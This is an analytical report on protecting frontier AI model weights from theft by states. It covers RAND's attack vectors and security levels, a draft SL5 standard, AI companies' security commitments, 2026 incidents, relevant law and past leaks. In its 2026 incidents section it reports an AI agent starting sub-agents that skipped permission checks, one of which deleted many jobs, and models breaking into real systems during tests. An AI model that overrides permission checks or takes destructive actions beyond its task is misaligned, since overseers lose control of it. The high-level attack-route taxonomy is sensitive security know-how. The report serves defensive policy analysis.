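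Google DeepMind combines parts of all these defences, which makes sense when it considers each danger separately. Combining them is harder for a single model with several dangerous abilities, because a thief gets all of them. The company expects society to adapt to stolen cyber capabilities, but it doubts that anyone can easily build defences against certain CBRN weapons. For those weapons, it has to rely on the thief not to use the model for them or lose its copy to someone who would.

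## What it would take to keep weights from a top state attacker

Whether more spending on security could prevent theft depends on what adequate security would involve. RAND's 2024 study lists the ways a thief could reach the weights and matches defences to them.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, according to their methods chapter, or 31, according to their conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and eight of those worked in information security. Most of the others came from government, the security industry or independent AI work, and two specialised in insider threats.

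The researchers listed a route to the weights if they found evidence that somebody had used it in a real attack. They also accepted a route if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that had never become public. This produced 38 routes, or "attack vectors", in nine categories:

| Category | What it covers | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
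| Unauthorised code | Making the company's machines run the attacker's software | 4 |
| Credentials | Obtaining and misusing employees' logins | 4 |
| Undermining access control | Breaking the system that checks who may enter | 4 |
| Bypassing security altogether | Finding a copy or an entrance that the main system doesn't protect | 3 |
| AI-specific attacks | Attacking machine-learning software, or copying a model through its answers | 5 |
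| Hard-to-reach data and networks | Eavesdropping, or reaching machines with no outside connection | 3 |
| Physical access | Entering buildings or tampering with equipment | 7 |
| Supply chain | Attacking through suppliers of software, hardware or services | 3 |
| Human intelligence | Recruiting, pressuring or planting staff | 5 |

Twelve of the 38 attack vectors depend on physical access or on people, so a company with flawless software would still be exposed. Extra spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another. A developer with excellent network security might still lose its model because somebody left a second copy on a less protected server.

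For each vector, the experts estimated how likely a single operation by each of the five classes of attacker would be to succeed. RAND converted their estimates into scores from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), with each point covering 20 percentage points. Bribing an employee, or otherwise winning their cooperation, scores 1 for amateurs (OC1) and lone professionals (OC2), 4 for crime syndicates (OC3) and a leading cyber institution's standard operations (OC4), and 5 for a top state's priority operations (OC5). Getting an agent hired by the company scores 1 for crime syndicates, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Planting a deliberate weakness in the products that control access scores just 2, even for OC5.

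Eight vectors score 1 for every class up to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, so in practice only states can use them. (The study's summary gives the number as "about a dozen".) RAND warns that many companies may have overlooked these vectors, because a company that worries only about criminals doesn't need to defend against them.

The scores are for an average technology company with only basic security, roughly SL1. An attack counts as a success if it gets the intruder closer to the weights, even if he needs several more steps to copy them. A score of 5 therefore doesn't mean that a state has an 80% chance of stealing the model. Each vector would be less likely to work against a well-protected company, but a state can try many and combine them.

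The scores are also least reliable where they matter most for theft by states. The experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 but much less about OC4 and OC5, and their answers varied most on physical access, suppliers, spies and other matters outside ordinary computer security. RAND gives several reasons why the estimates may be too low. States probably have methods that the experts did not know about. A state that has already built its tools also pays very little to use them again, so the full cost of developing an attack is a poor predictor of whether a state would attempt it.

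### From SL3 to SL5

RAND placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers could use the attack that it stops. SL1 and SL2 mostly consist of things that any careful company does, such as updating software promptly and requiring a second proof of identity at login. They do not protect against a company's own employees. The higher levels do, and they change how the company works:

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
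|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few centrally managed locations | Physically separate setups with few, managed connections | A completely isolated network, or special tamper-proof devices |
| How people use them | Through restricted software, or in a sealed room | Through specialised hardware that cannot run other programs | In person, apart from connections that production needs |
| Limits on output | On some interfaces | On every connection, enforced by hardware | Several people approve anything that leaves the isolated network |
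| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Security team | At least two dozen people, or 5% of staff if that is more | About 100 people or more | Also a dedicated team searching for unknown software flaws |

At SL3, the defender assumes that the attacker may already be an employee or control an employee's computer. Anyone who can read the weights can copy them, so even authorised researchers lose the ability to read them directly. RAND suggests three ways for them to keep working. They could use a simple interface that the security team has certified, such as one that accepts and returns text. They could run any code they like on a server whose total output is tightly limited. Or they could work freely on computers with no outside connection, in a room where nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

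The study would also allow only 100 people to use the output-limited server, 50 to use the sealed room and 20 to copy the weights. Every additional person is someone a foreign service could recruit or impersonate. The three arrangements would hinder research, because many existing tools give full access to the weights and would satisfy none of them. These tools include popular software for interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

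Output limits work because a model is very large and its answers are small. In one of RAND's examples, a server may send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. Over a year that comes to

0.4 MB × 8,760 hours ≈ 3,500 MB, or 3.5 GB.

At that rate, a thief would need about 285 years to remove a one-terabyte model. In another example, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte a month, so one researcher would need 83 years to remove the same model. But RAND would allow up to 50 accounts with this quota, and someone who controlled all of them would need only 20 months. This is a good reason to keep the number of accounts small and to limit the total they can take out together.

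At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software to enforce the most important rules, because an intruder who takes over a computer can change a limit set in its software but cannot make a slow cable carry more data. RAND therefore recommends using hardware to limit the total data that can leave each protected setup. It suggests a ceiling of about 5% of the size of the weights per year, so a full copy would take about 20 years.

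The real margin is smaller, because a less precise version of a model takes up much less space and still works fairly well, and part of a model might be dangerous by itself. RAND advises defenders to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they look, which reduces the 20 years to two at most. A preprint from January 2026 found that thieves could compress weights far more than defenders had assumed, which would make theft faster. Defenders who rely on output limits may have to keep tightening them as compression improves.

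Tighter limits also affect customers. For a model of one terabyte, a limit of 5% a year is 50 gigabytes, or about 1,600 bytes (260 English words) a second. That may be plenty for a single server, but it is far too little for a popular chat application if the protected setup is a whole data centre, which the study also allows. A large service would need many separate setups, each with its own copy of the weights to guard. RAND reports a heated debate among its experts about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate users, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely damage normal use.

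The experts were much closer to agreement on confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them, and anyone who controls the machine then may be able to read them. Confidential computing decrypts and uses the weights inside a sealed area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment. This area generates the encryption key, never releases it, and runs only code that the developer has audited and signed in advance. That code decrypts the weights, computes an answer and outputs only the answer. An administrator who controlled the rest of the machine would see only encrypted weights.

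RAND found overwhelming agreement that confidential computing would be a major improvement and was feasible in the near term. In mid-2024, though, it was not ready for production use on AI chips, and the existing versions did not protect against physical attacks on the chip. It also protects only the weights, so a customer can still misuse the model.

The table includes several layers of defence because states know of many software flaws that nobody else does, and any single barrier may fail without warning. RAND counts a layer as independent if the security team believes it would hold even after all the others had failed. Suppose, for illustration, that a state had a 50% chance of getting through each layer. Its chance of getting through all of them would be 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and about 0.4% with eight. This calculation works only if the layers are independent. A spy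 in the security team might get past several at once, which is partly why SL4 also calls for stricter monitoring of employees and vetting of investors.

At SL4, the security team can also veto product and research plans, even commercially important ones, and the company spends a significant part of its budget on security. At SL5, if a production system fails and the only way to repair it would break a security rule, the system stays down. Nobody works on the isolated systems alone, armed guards protect them, and senior staff get personal protection in case somebody threatens them.

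### RAND's verdict on SL5

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". It thought nobody using standard products and methods could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary work might take years.

Serving customers is the hardest part, because a developer can train a model on an isolated network, but a hosted model has to receive questions from outside and send back answers. The study proposes a new kind of device, modelled on the hardware that protects the most sensitive encryption keys. The weights would exist only inside a tamper-proof case that could run and fine-tune the model but had no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no working example and did not resolve how such devices would communicate quickly enough to run a large model.

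RAND says its list of SL5 measures excludes anything that needs new scientific research or whose feasibility is unknown. The gap between existing security and SL5 was therefore mostly a matter of engineering, money and time. That supports the view that weights can be stolen because developers haven't invested enough in security, but only if the measures would work, and the experts disagreed about that. Their views ranged from SL3 being sufficient to nothing being sufficient. They agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued about a few details of SL3, and had quite different conceptions of SL4 and SL5.

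Some experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. The most controversial measures at the top two security levels were those that would do the most harm to productivity and company culture. Even experts who agreed on which measures belonged at a given level often disagreed about which mattered most.

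Optimists think two dozen security staff and some inconvenience to researchers could be enough, while pessimists think even eight layers of defense would not be. Interviews cannot settle this, and the most relevant evidence is probably secret.

### A first standard for SL5

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force published a preliminary draft, version 0.1, of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency contributed, though contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

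The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains smaller areas called Weight Enclaves, which hold the systems that work directly with the weights. Each enclave has to fit within one facility and runs only software that the developer has tested and signed. Physical limits on an enclave's connections are meant to prevent a thief from removing the weights even if every other defence has failed. Staff who need to move more data than these limits allow have to carry it on encrypted physical media.

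The buildings follow the construction rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle highly classified information. They have shielded walls, almost no windows and no wireless devices. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following an authorised person in. Only staff at the highest of five levels of vetting may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Two people must also authorise any operation on the weights.

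Some of these measures would take years to build, so Thiergart and colleagues begin with whatever takes longest. A company can change its login rules in an afternoon, but it cannot quickly add shielding to a finished data centre. Security features in AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models, also take years to develop, and customers can influence them only before the design is finished.

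Nearly two years after RAND's study, Thiergart and colleagues found that confidential computing on these chips still has gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to protect itself. Commercial designs are also still not meant to withstand physical attacks.

The Task Force wants companies to be able to switch quickly to SL5 by 2028 or 2029. This requires the buildings, chips and vetted staff to be in place already, so a company with only written policies could not switch quickly.

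The timetable may also be too slow. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating its AI research, and they cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. If OpenAI is right and a developer reaches SL5 only in 2029, states could have about a year to steal the kind of model the standard is mainly meant to protect.

The draft would probably require spending on special buildings, shielded equipment and armed guards, but its effects on research may be a greater burden. Developers increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, which means constantly exchanging large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the draft's limits may make such training infeasible or require very different methods. They suggest, as pure speculation, that a company might carry each day's updates between sites on physical media. They hope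 for a better answer but do not yet know whether encryption can make a long-distance network link safe enough against a state.

Researchers could also no longer write and test code interactively next to the weights. They could still experiment in a less restricted part of the network, but code would have to pass testing before entering an enclave. Staff would undergo background investigations and close monitoring, and those with the most sensitive access would face restrictions after leaving the company. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private vetting can be good enough without a government's help. Their doubt seems reasonable, since a company has no access to classified intelligence about foreign spies.

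Data from outside is another unsolved problem. A model needs new text, code and images, and an attacker may have tampered with any of them. Under the draft, all such material would stay in a separate area until automated tools had checked it, and people would review whatever the tools flagged. But Thiergart and colleagues say the best existing tools are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. So a company could follow the draft exactly and still depend on a research breakthrough.

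The draft's isolated network is for developing, training and internally using a model, which is its biggest limitation for the access-control argument. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most advanced models to earn more by doing research inside the company than by answering customers. They may be right, but identity checks, filters and account bans are for customers, and a model that no customer can use hardly needs them. The access-control argument is about hosted models, which would still need something like the device RAND proposed.

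A developer could keep its strongest model on the isolated network and sell access to a weaker one with less protection. This would keep the most dangerous capabilities from states and terrorists for some time. But developers usually want to sell their best models eventually, and a model with the same capabilities would then be hosted with weaker security. SL5 for internal models would therefore delay the problem for as long as the company was willing to forgo the revenue.

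### Research ideas are harder to guard

A state that fails to steal the weights might steal the knowledge needed to train a similar model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect "algorithmic insights", their term for unpublished techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

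The measures that best protect weights do much less to protect research ideas. A slow network connection can make copying out a terabyte of weights take years, but a researcher can explain an important idea in a few sentences. Participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' workshop said that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A developer can also keep its weights in a few secure locations, while its ideas are spread across documents, code, messages and the memories of employees, who go to conferences and change jobs.

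Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 attack vectors, including six that apply specifically to insights. The experts worried most about human intelligence, including what employees reveal by accident. They rated several vectors as feasible even for amateurs because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

The recommended defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research so that each person knows only part of it. At the lower levels, teams share sensitive results only with those who need them. At the fourth level, encryption separates the groups, and employees face strict rules on foreign travel and must report personal relationships. At the fifth, nobody works on more than one of the most sensitive areas or takes the work home, and the company may provide living quarters on site. AI researchers often make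 progress by combining ideas from different areas, so these rules would probably slow research. The experts mostly agreed that strong measures would work better and cost more, but not on whether the protection was worth it.

Who gets the insights matters a great deal. A thief with only a training method, unlike one with the weights, still needs the chips, data and engineers to train a model. A rich state may have all of these, and the method will help it with every model it trains afterwards. A terrorist group usually has none of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note an exception for techniques that cheaply improve a finished model, since a small team could apply them to a model that anyone can download.

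Securing weights alone therefore does more to keep capabilities from terrorists than from states. A developer could reach SL5 for its weights, but if its staff revealed its research ideas at a conference dinner, a foreign laboratory could still build something similar within a year or two.

### Four developers and one thief

Security levels do not give the probability that a developer will keep its weights. One definition of "state-proof" security, from an internet forum, is an 80 to 90% chance of holding out against states for two years. This would be impressive for one company, but several companies may have comparably dangerous models. Suppose that there are four, that states target them equally, and that what happens to one has no effect on the others. If each has a 90% chance of holding out, the chance of at least one theft within two years is

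1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

If each has an 80% chance, it is

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59.

So four developers that all meet the definition would still have a 34 to 59% chance of losing at least one model between them. If the same odds applied for another two years, the chance over the whole period would be 57 to 83%.

The assumption that states target all developers equally may be wrong, because a state that needs only one model can concentrate on the one that is easiest to steal. Suppose that three developers each have a 90% chance of preventing theft and a fourth has only a 50% chance. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.9³ × 0.5 ≈ 0.64, and spending more on security at the first three could not bring it below 50%. A state may instead care more about getting the most capable model than the easiest one, in which case the leading developer needs better security than the rest.

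The thefts may not be independent, because the developers share suppliers. At one extreme, a state would steal either all four companies' models or none, because they would share the same weakness. The chance of at least one theft would then be only 10 to 20%. At the other extreme, no two thefts would happen together, perhaps because the first put the other companies on guard, and the chance of at least one would be 40 to 80%.

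On the original assumptions, each of the four companies would need about a 97.4% chance of keeping its weights for two years to give a 90% chance that all four do, because 0.974⁴ ≈ 0.90. RAND's SL5 is a much weaker standard, since it requires only a plausible claim to stop most top-priority operations.

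## How far AI companies' security falls short

Anthropic says it could not keep its weights from a state that attacked with newly developed methods. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that stopping such a state would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In August it added that no other frontier developer could stop one either, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the document.

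The first statement is good evidence, because a company has little to gain from announcing that its most valuable property is exposed. The second is weaker evidence, because Anthropic presumably knows few details of its competitors' defences, and its own weakness looks less bad if they all share it.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic's security standard for its stronger models is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Under it, the company aims to protect the models' weights against criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies and some insiders. It does not aim to protect them against states that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, or "sophisticated insiders".

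"Sophisticated" is misleading here, because Anthropic applies it to anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer with the right permissions would count. Until 14 May 2025, the company had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision.

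Zach Stein-Perlman disagreed in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, pointing out that Anthropic changed the standard just before it had to meet it, presumably because it couldn't meet the old version. He also argued that many outsiders can hack an employee, so a company vulnerable to many of its insiders is vulnerable to those outsiders too.

Two of the ten security controls Anthropic lists partly address his point. A second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights, and sensitive systems reject commands from outside approved network locations, even when the sender has valid credentials. A hacker who took over one employee's account would still have to get past both. The controls would do less to stop a real employee who persuades a colleague that a request is routine.

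Anthropic used to promise a stricter standard for its future models, ASL-4, which "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", as quoted by AI Lab Watch. Stein-Perlman noted in 2025 that no other company said it wanted to do this, though he doubted that Anthropic was on track. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and protection against states is now only a recommendation.

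The gap between the security Anthropic recommends and the security it promises is widest for the most dangerous models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) recommends roughly SL4 security for a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, but Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For a model that could automate AI research, the policy again recommends roughly SL4, along with a strong argument that stealing the model would not make anyone, including people backed by "top-tier states", much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to finish some experimental security projects, keep central records of all critical development work and improve its testing.

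SL4 seems too low for that recommendation, since RAND designed it to stop only the standard operations of leading cyber institutions. Anthropic may be reasoning that some states would not count as threats. It would set security to withstand the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, assuming the regime would require its members to keep any model safe, including a stolen one. If China and the United States both joined such a regime, SL4 might be enough. No such regime exists, so for now the recommended security would have to stop both countries' best hackers.

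OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a security standard for models with "High" capability. According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI did not say which attackers the standard should stop, and described the measures so vaguely that it was hard to tell whether the company was meeting it. OpenAI said it would define a stricter standard for "Critical" models later. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter post by Attack Surface AI, credits OpenAI with requiring extra safeguards for Critical models during development, even if it never releases them, but says the details were vague or missing. Those details became urgent in September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

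xAI made the boldest claim. In August 2025 it said its security was good enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. Stein-Perlman found this very implausible, since even Google did not claim as much and xAI offered no evidence. On the same day, news reports revealed that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with its chatbot, Grok. Meta said least. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, it promised to protect its most dangerous models from hacking and theft only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

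| Company and date of the promise | Attackers it means to stop | Attackers it leaves out | RAND level implied | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to August 2026 | Criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies, insiders without access to systems that process weights | States that target it, about ten state-like groups, insiders with such access | About SL3, but weaker on insiders | Required only for certain future risk reports |
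| OpenAI, 2025 | None named | None named | SL2 or slightly better, in AI Lab Watch's reading | Promises public summaries of audits, some of them independent |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Depends on the model's capabilities | At most levels, states; at the highest, their top-priority operations | SL2+ to SL4, as recommendations | None in the earlier version that AI Lab Watch read |
| xAI, August 2025 | Motivated non-state attackers | States, by implication | About SL3, if true | None offered in support of the claim |
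| Meta, February 2025 | None named | None named | None stated | None specified for security |

Even these promises are conditional. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, though it would have to say so publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind says it may not adopt its own recommendations unless others adopt similar ones.

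### What outsiders estimate

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave probably the best-informed public estimate in a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and working towards a solid SL3, that a few very advanced ones might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said no company had stated this publicly. Her work brings her into contact with the companies, so she probably relied partly on private knowledge, which outsiders cannot check.

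She also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, although she expected companies to end this. A company with weights on a laptop would not have met SL3, however good the rest of its security was.

Stein-Perlman relied on what companies had published by August 2025. He guessed OpenAI was slightly above SL2, believed Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2, and thought Anthropic's protection would be adequate for its models at the time if its claims were true. Anyone can read the same documents, but a company's security may be much better or worse than they suggest.

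In 2026 Attack Surface AI put the frontier companies at roughly SL3. It did not explain how it reached that overall rating, but it compared some of Anthropic's published controls with RAND's lists. Anthropic allows only approved software on employees' devices, which RAND asks for at SL4. It also uses network settings to limit how much data can leave sensitive systems, but SL4 requires hardware to enforce that limit.

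The companies may have improved by about half a level in a year, or the two estimates may differ because different people made them. Neither estimate puts any company fully at SL4. A company at SL3 is exposed to a state's standard operations as well as its few top-priority ones.

Holding the weights in many places makes the problem worse. Anthropic served Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. According to rud.is, Anthropic warned in August that new computing capacity was arriving from providers whose security was not equally mature. Good controls at Anthropic's own offices would not fully make up for weaker security at a provider.

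In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It also writes that security depends on the weakest link, so the improvements it does not complete are a reason to worry. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If both dates are right, such a model could exist for several months before the company meets its security target.

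The company has changed its mind about isolated networks, which the SL5 Task Force considers essential. In May 2026 it doubted they were feasible within one or two years, and it postponed a study of their cost by more than four months to work on ordinary security first. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not given much attention to the matching physical security.

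Isolation is possible for some customers. Anthropic already provides a version of Claude on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user has a security clearance and works inside an accredited network, but most of its customers could not work under those conditions.

### What went wrong in 2026

Most of the known lapses of 2026 are Anthropic's, partly because it publishes more about its failures, so a competitor with a cleaner public record may just have disclosed less. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company had disclosed alarming things it did not have to, and that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad.

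In March, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview before Anthropic meant to announce it. Later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither mistake exposed any weights. They show that Anthropic was careless about what it published, but they are weak evidence about the security of the separate systems that store its models.

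A breach in April was more serious. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that let them use models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Attack Surface AI, apparently describing the same breach, reports that unauthorised users gained access to the model on the day Anthropic launched its restricted programme.

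The restriction on Mythos failed for two weeks without anyone taking the model's weights. An API key gives no access to them. Anthropic cut off the contractors within 90 minutes of learning about the breach, but it learned of it from an outsider's tip rather than its own monitoring.

Anthropic also discovered that a setting had switched off its blocking biology classifiers for all its human-feedback contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. According to rud.is, this affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting also stopped the system from recording which exchanges the classifiers would have flagged.

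This resembles what theft does to Greenblatt's monitoring, since the monitors could no longer catch any dangerous queries. But Anthropic still had transcripts to search, which a developer would not have after a theft. When Anthropic later ran another classifier over the transcripts, the classifier flagged 62 that were not from authorised safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse.

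In the incident closest to weight security, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

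Anthropic has not said that these agents could reach weights, and it has since added controls that would very likely have stopped them from skipping the checks. But the company could not see some activity near its most sensitive systems, and its monitoring still does not cover every employee and every use of such clusters. An intruder who took over an unmonitored account might benefit from the same gap, although the limits on outgoing data and the rule that two people must approve access would still apply.

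In July Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real computer systems during three security tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an outside company had misconfigured the test environment, which gave the models internet access. thezvi notes that Anthropic discovered this only through a large review prompted by similar trouble at OpenAI. The incidents show that Anthropic can overlook a serious security failure at a supplier, but not that anyone could get in and copy weights, since the models were attacking outwards.

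### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the machines that hold them. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, which must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any others the company expects.

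The code does not explicitly name states, so whether it covers them depends largely on which attackers a company expects. In *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic says it may at some point be a target of the world's best-resourced attackers. That sounds like an expectation, or at least the beginning of one, and a regulator could reasonably ask why the company's security standard excludes such attackers.

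Unlike ASL-3, the code also makes no exception for insiders who can reach the systems that process weights. Anthropic may still be complying with the code, because it handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic says this framework covers the protection of weights, and the framework may define the attackers differently from ASL-3.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is less specific about attackers. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by describing SL2 protection and providing it.

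SB 53 also makes companies report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, this rule would not require the developer to tell anyone. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommends counting any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody has been hurt. That would be a clear improvement, because governments could respond to a theft before anyone used the model to cause harm.

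Following these rules does not guarantee security. The research organisation METR based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. METR warns that it does not believe the framework would reduce risks to acceptable levels, and that the framework may not fully comply with the rules.

### The companies' defence of their security

Anthropic listed ten controls in both February and August, but rud.is reports that by August the company had redacted caveats about six of them without identifying which six. Companies can reasonably say that they should not publish the weaknesses in their defences, since a thief would find such caveats useful.

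But a company can name the attackers it expects to stop without helping them much, as Anthropic does. It can also show the details to independent experts in confidence. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a risk report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits so much that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested a review of the August report, but thezvi says it did not.

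Such a review might not reveal much about weight security anyway, because Anthropic's rules require reviewers to have experience in testing models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, but not in stopping spies. Weight security needs the kind of check that a METR employee carried out in early 2026, when he or she spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since promised to give embedded outside evaluators deeper access, which could help if some of them are security specialists.

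Secrecy also weakens the companies' second reply, that no company can afford SL5 alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic once committed to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. It now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. If one company paused to improve its security while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI develops.

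Even Stein-Perlman, who is very critical of the companies, thinks none of them should adopt SL5 unilaterally. The main drawback is lost speed, which money can't easily restore. OpenAI, worth $852 billion in March 2026, could afford plenty of guards and shielded rooms, but its researchers would still work more slowly on an isolated network. The companies are right about this, but they can hardly coordinate if none of them can show the others how secure it is, and AI Lab Watch expects each to suspect its competitors of cutting corners.

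The argument also does not justify failing to prepare. Stein-Perlman believes that building the ability to switch to SL5 would take a couple of years even in a hurry, and a company can do much of that work without slowing its current research. He also asked companies to say what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors. Anthropic now does something close to this by publishing recommendations that it admits it may not follow. It deserves credit for that, although its answer is SL4 and his was SL5.

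If the companies are right about cost, they have a good excuse for falling short on security, but that does not make premise 1 of the access-control argument true.

The third reply is that today's models do not need protection from states. This was fair in 2025, when the companies said their models might help extremists, but not states, make biological weapons.

The shortfall in security is harder to defend for the models of 2026. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities, yet rud.is points out that the company's scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. A model can therefore be too dangerous to sell freely without the policy requiring stronger security for its weights. A state's hackers are also among the people best able to use such a model.

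A company's most capable model may be one it has not released. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had an internal model, somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that it did not plan to release. Attack Surface AI argues that companies should protect such models first, because they may lack the safeguards of public versions and may have access to the systems that train their successors. It proposes that companies protect them at least well enough to stop OC4 attackers, while continuing to use weaker protection for the models they sell. This would be cheaper than moving everything to SL4 at once, but it would leave the commercial models about as exposed as they are now.

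Access controls may make this exposure worse. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it verifies customers more strictly, keeps more of their data and makes distillation harder, because these measures make the same capability more difficult to get through an account.

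## Whether states have tried, and whether anyone would know

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights by anyone as of December 2025. At the end of September 2026, Alper reported for Reuters that few cases of weight theft by malicious actors were known (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). That wording allows for some known cases, and the number depends partly on whether leaks count as theft.

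### Leaks, break-ins and one conviction

In the best-known cases where developers lost control of model weights, the weights leaked through people who had received them legitimately. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of LLaMA, its language model, to researchers it had approved. About a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. RAND (2024) counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

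Hosted access prevents this kind of leak. Leaks are also easy to notice, since the leaker publishes the file. A state that stole weights would usually want to keep them secret, so the public could miss every theft even if it knew about every leak.

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of the company's AI designs from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the public or the FBI. Outsiders cannot check that belief, so the case is poor evidence about states. But it shows that an AI company can know about a break-in for more than a year before the public does.

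The attribution is much stronger for a break-in at Microsoft. In January 2024 the company announced that a group called Midnight Blizzard had been reading some of its corporate email, including senior executives' email, since late November. The American and British governments identify the group with Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers took emails and documents and later got into some source code, but Microsoft reported no theft of AI models. Still, a state's hackers had spent weeks inside a company that hosts OpenAI's models for its cloud customers.

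Prosecutors came closest to proving that someone stole AI secrets for a foreign government in the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. They would help someone build a data centre for training large models, but that person would still have to build it and train a model there. The department's list of stolen secrets does not include weights.

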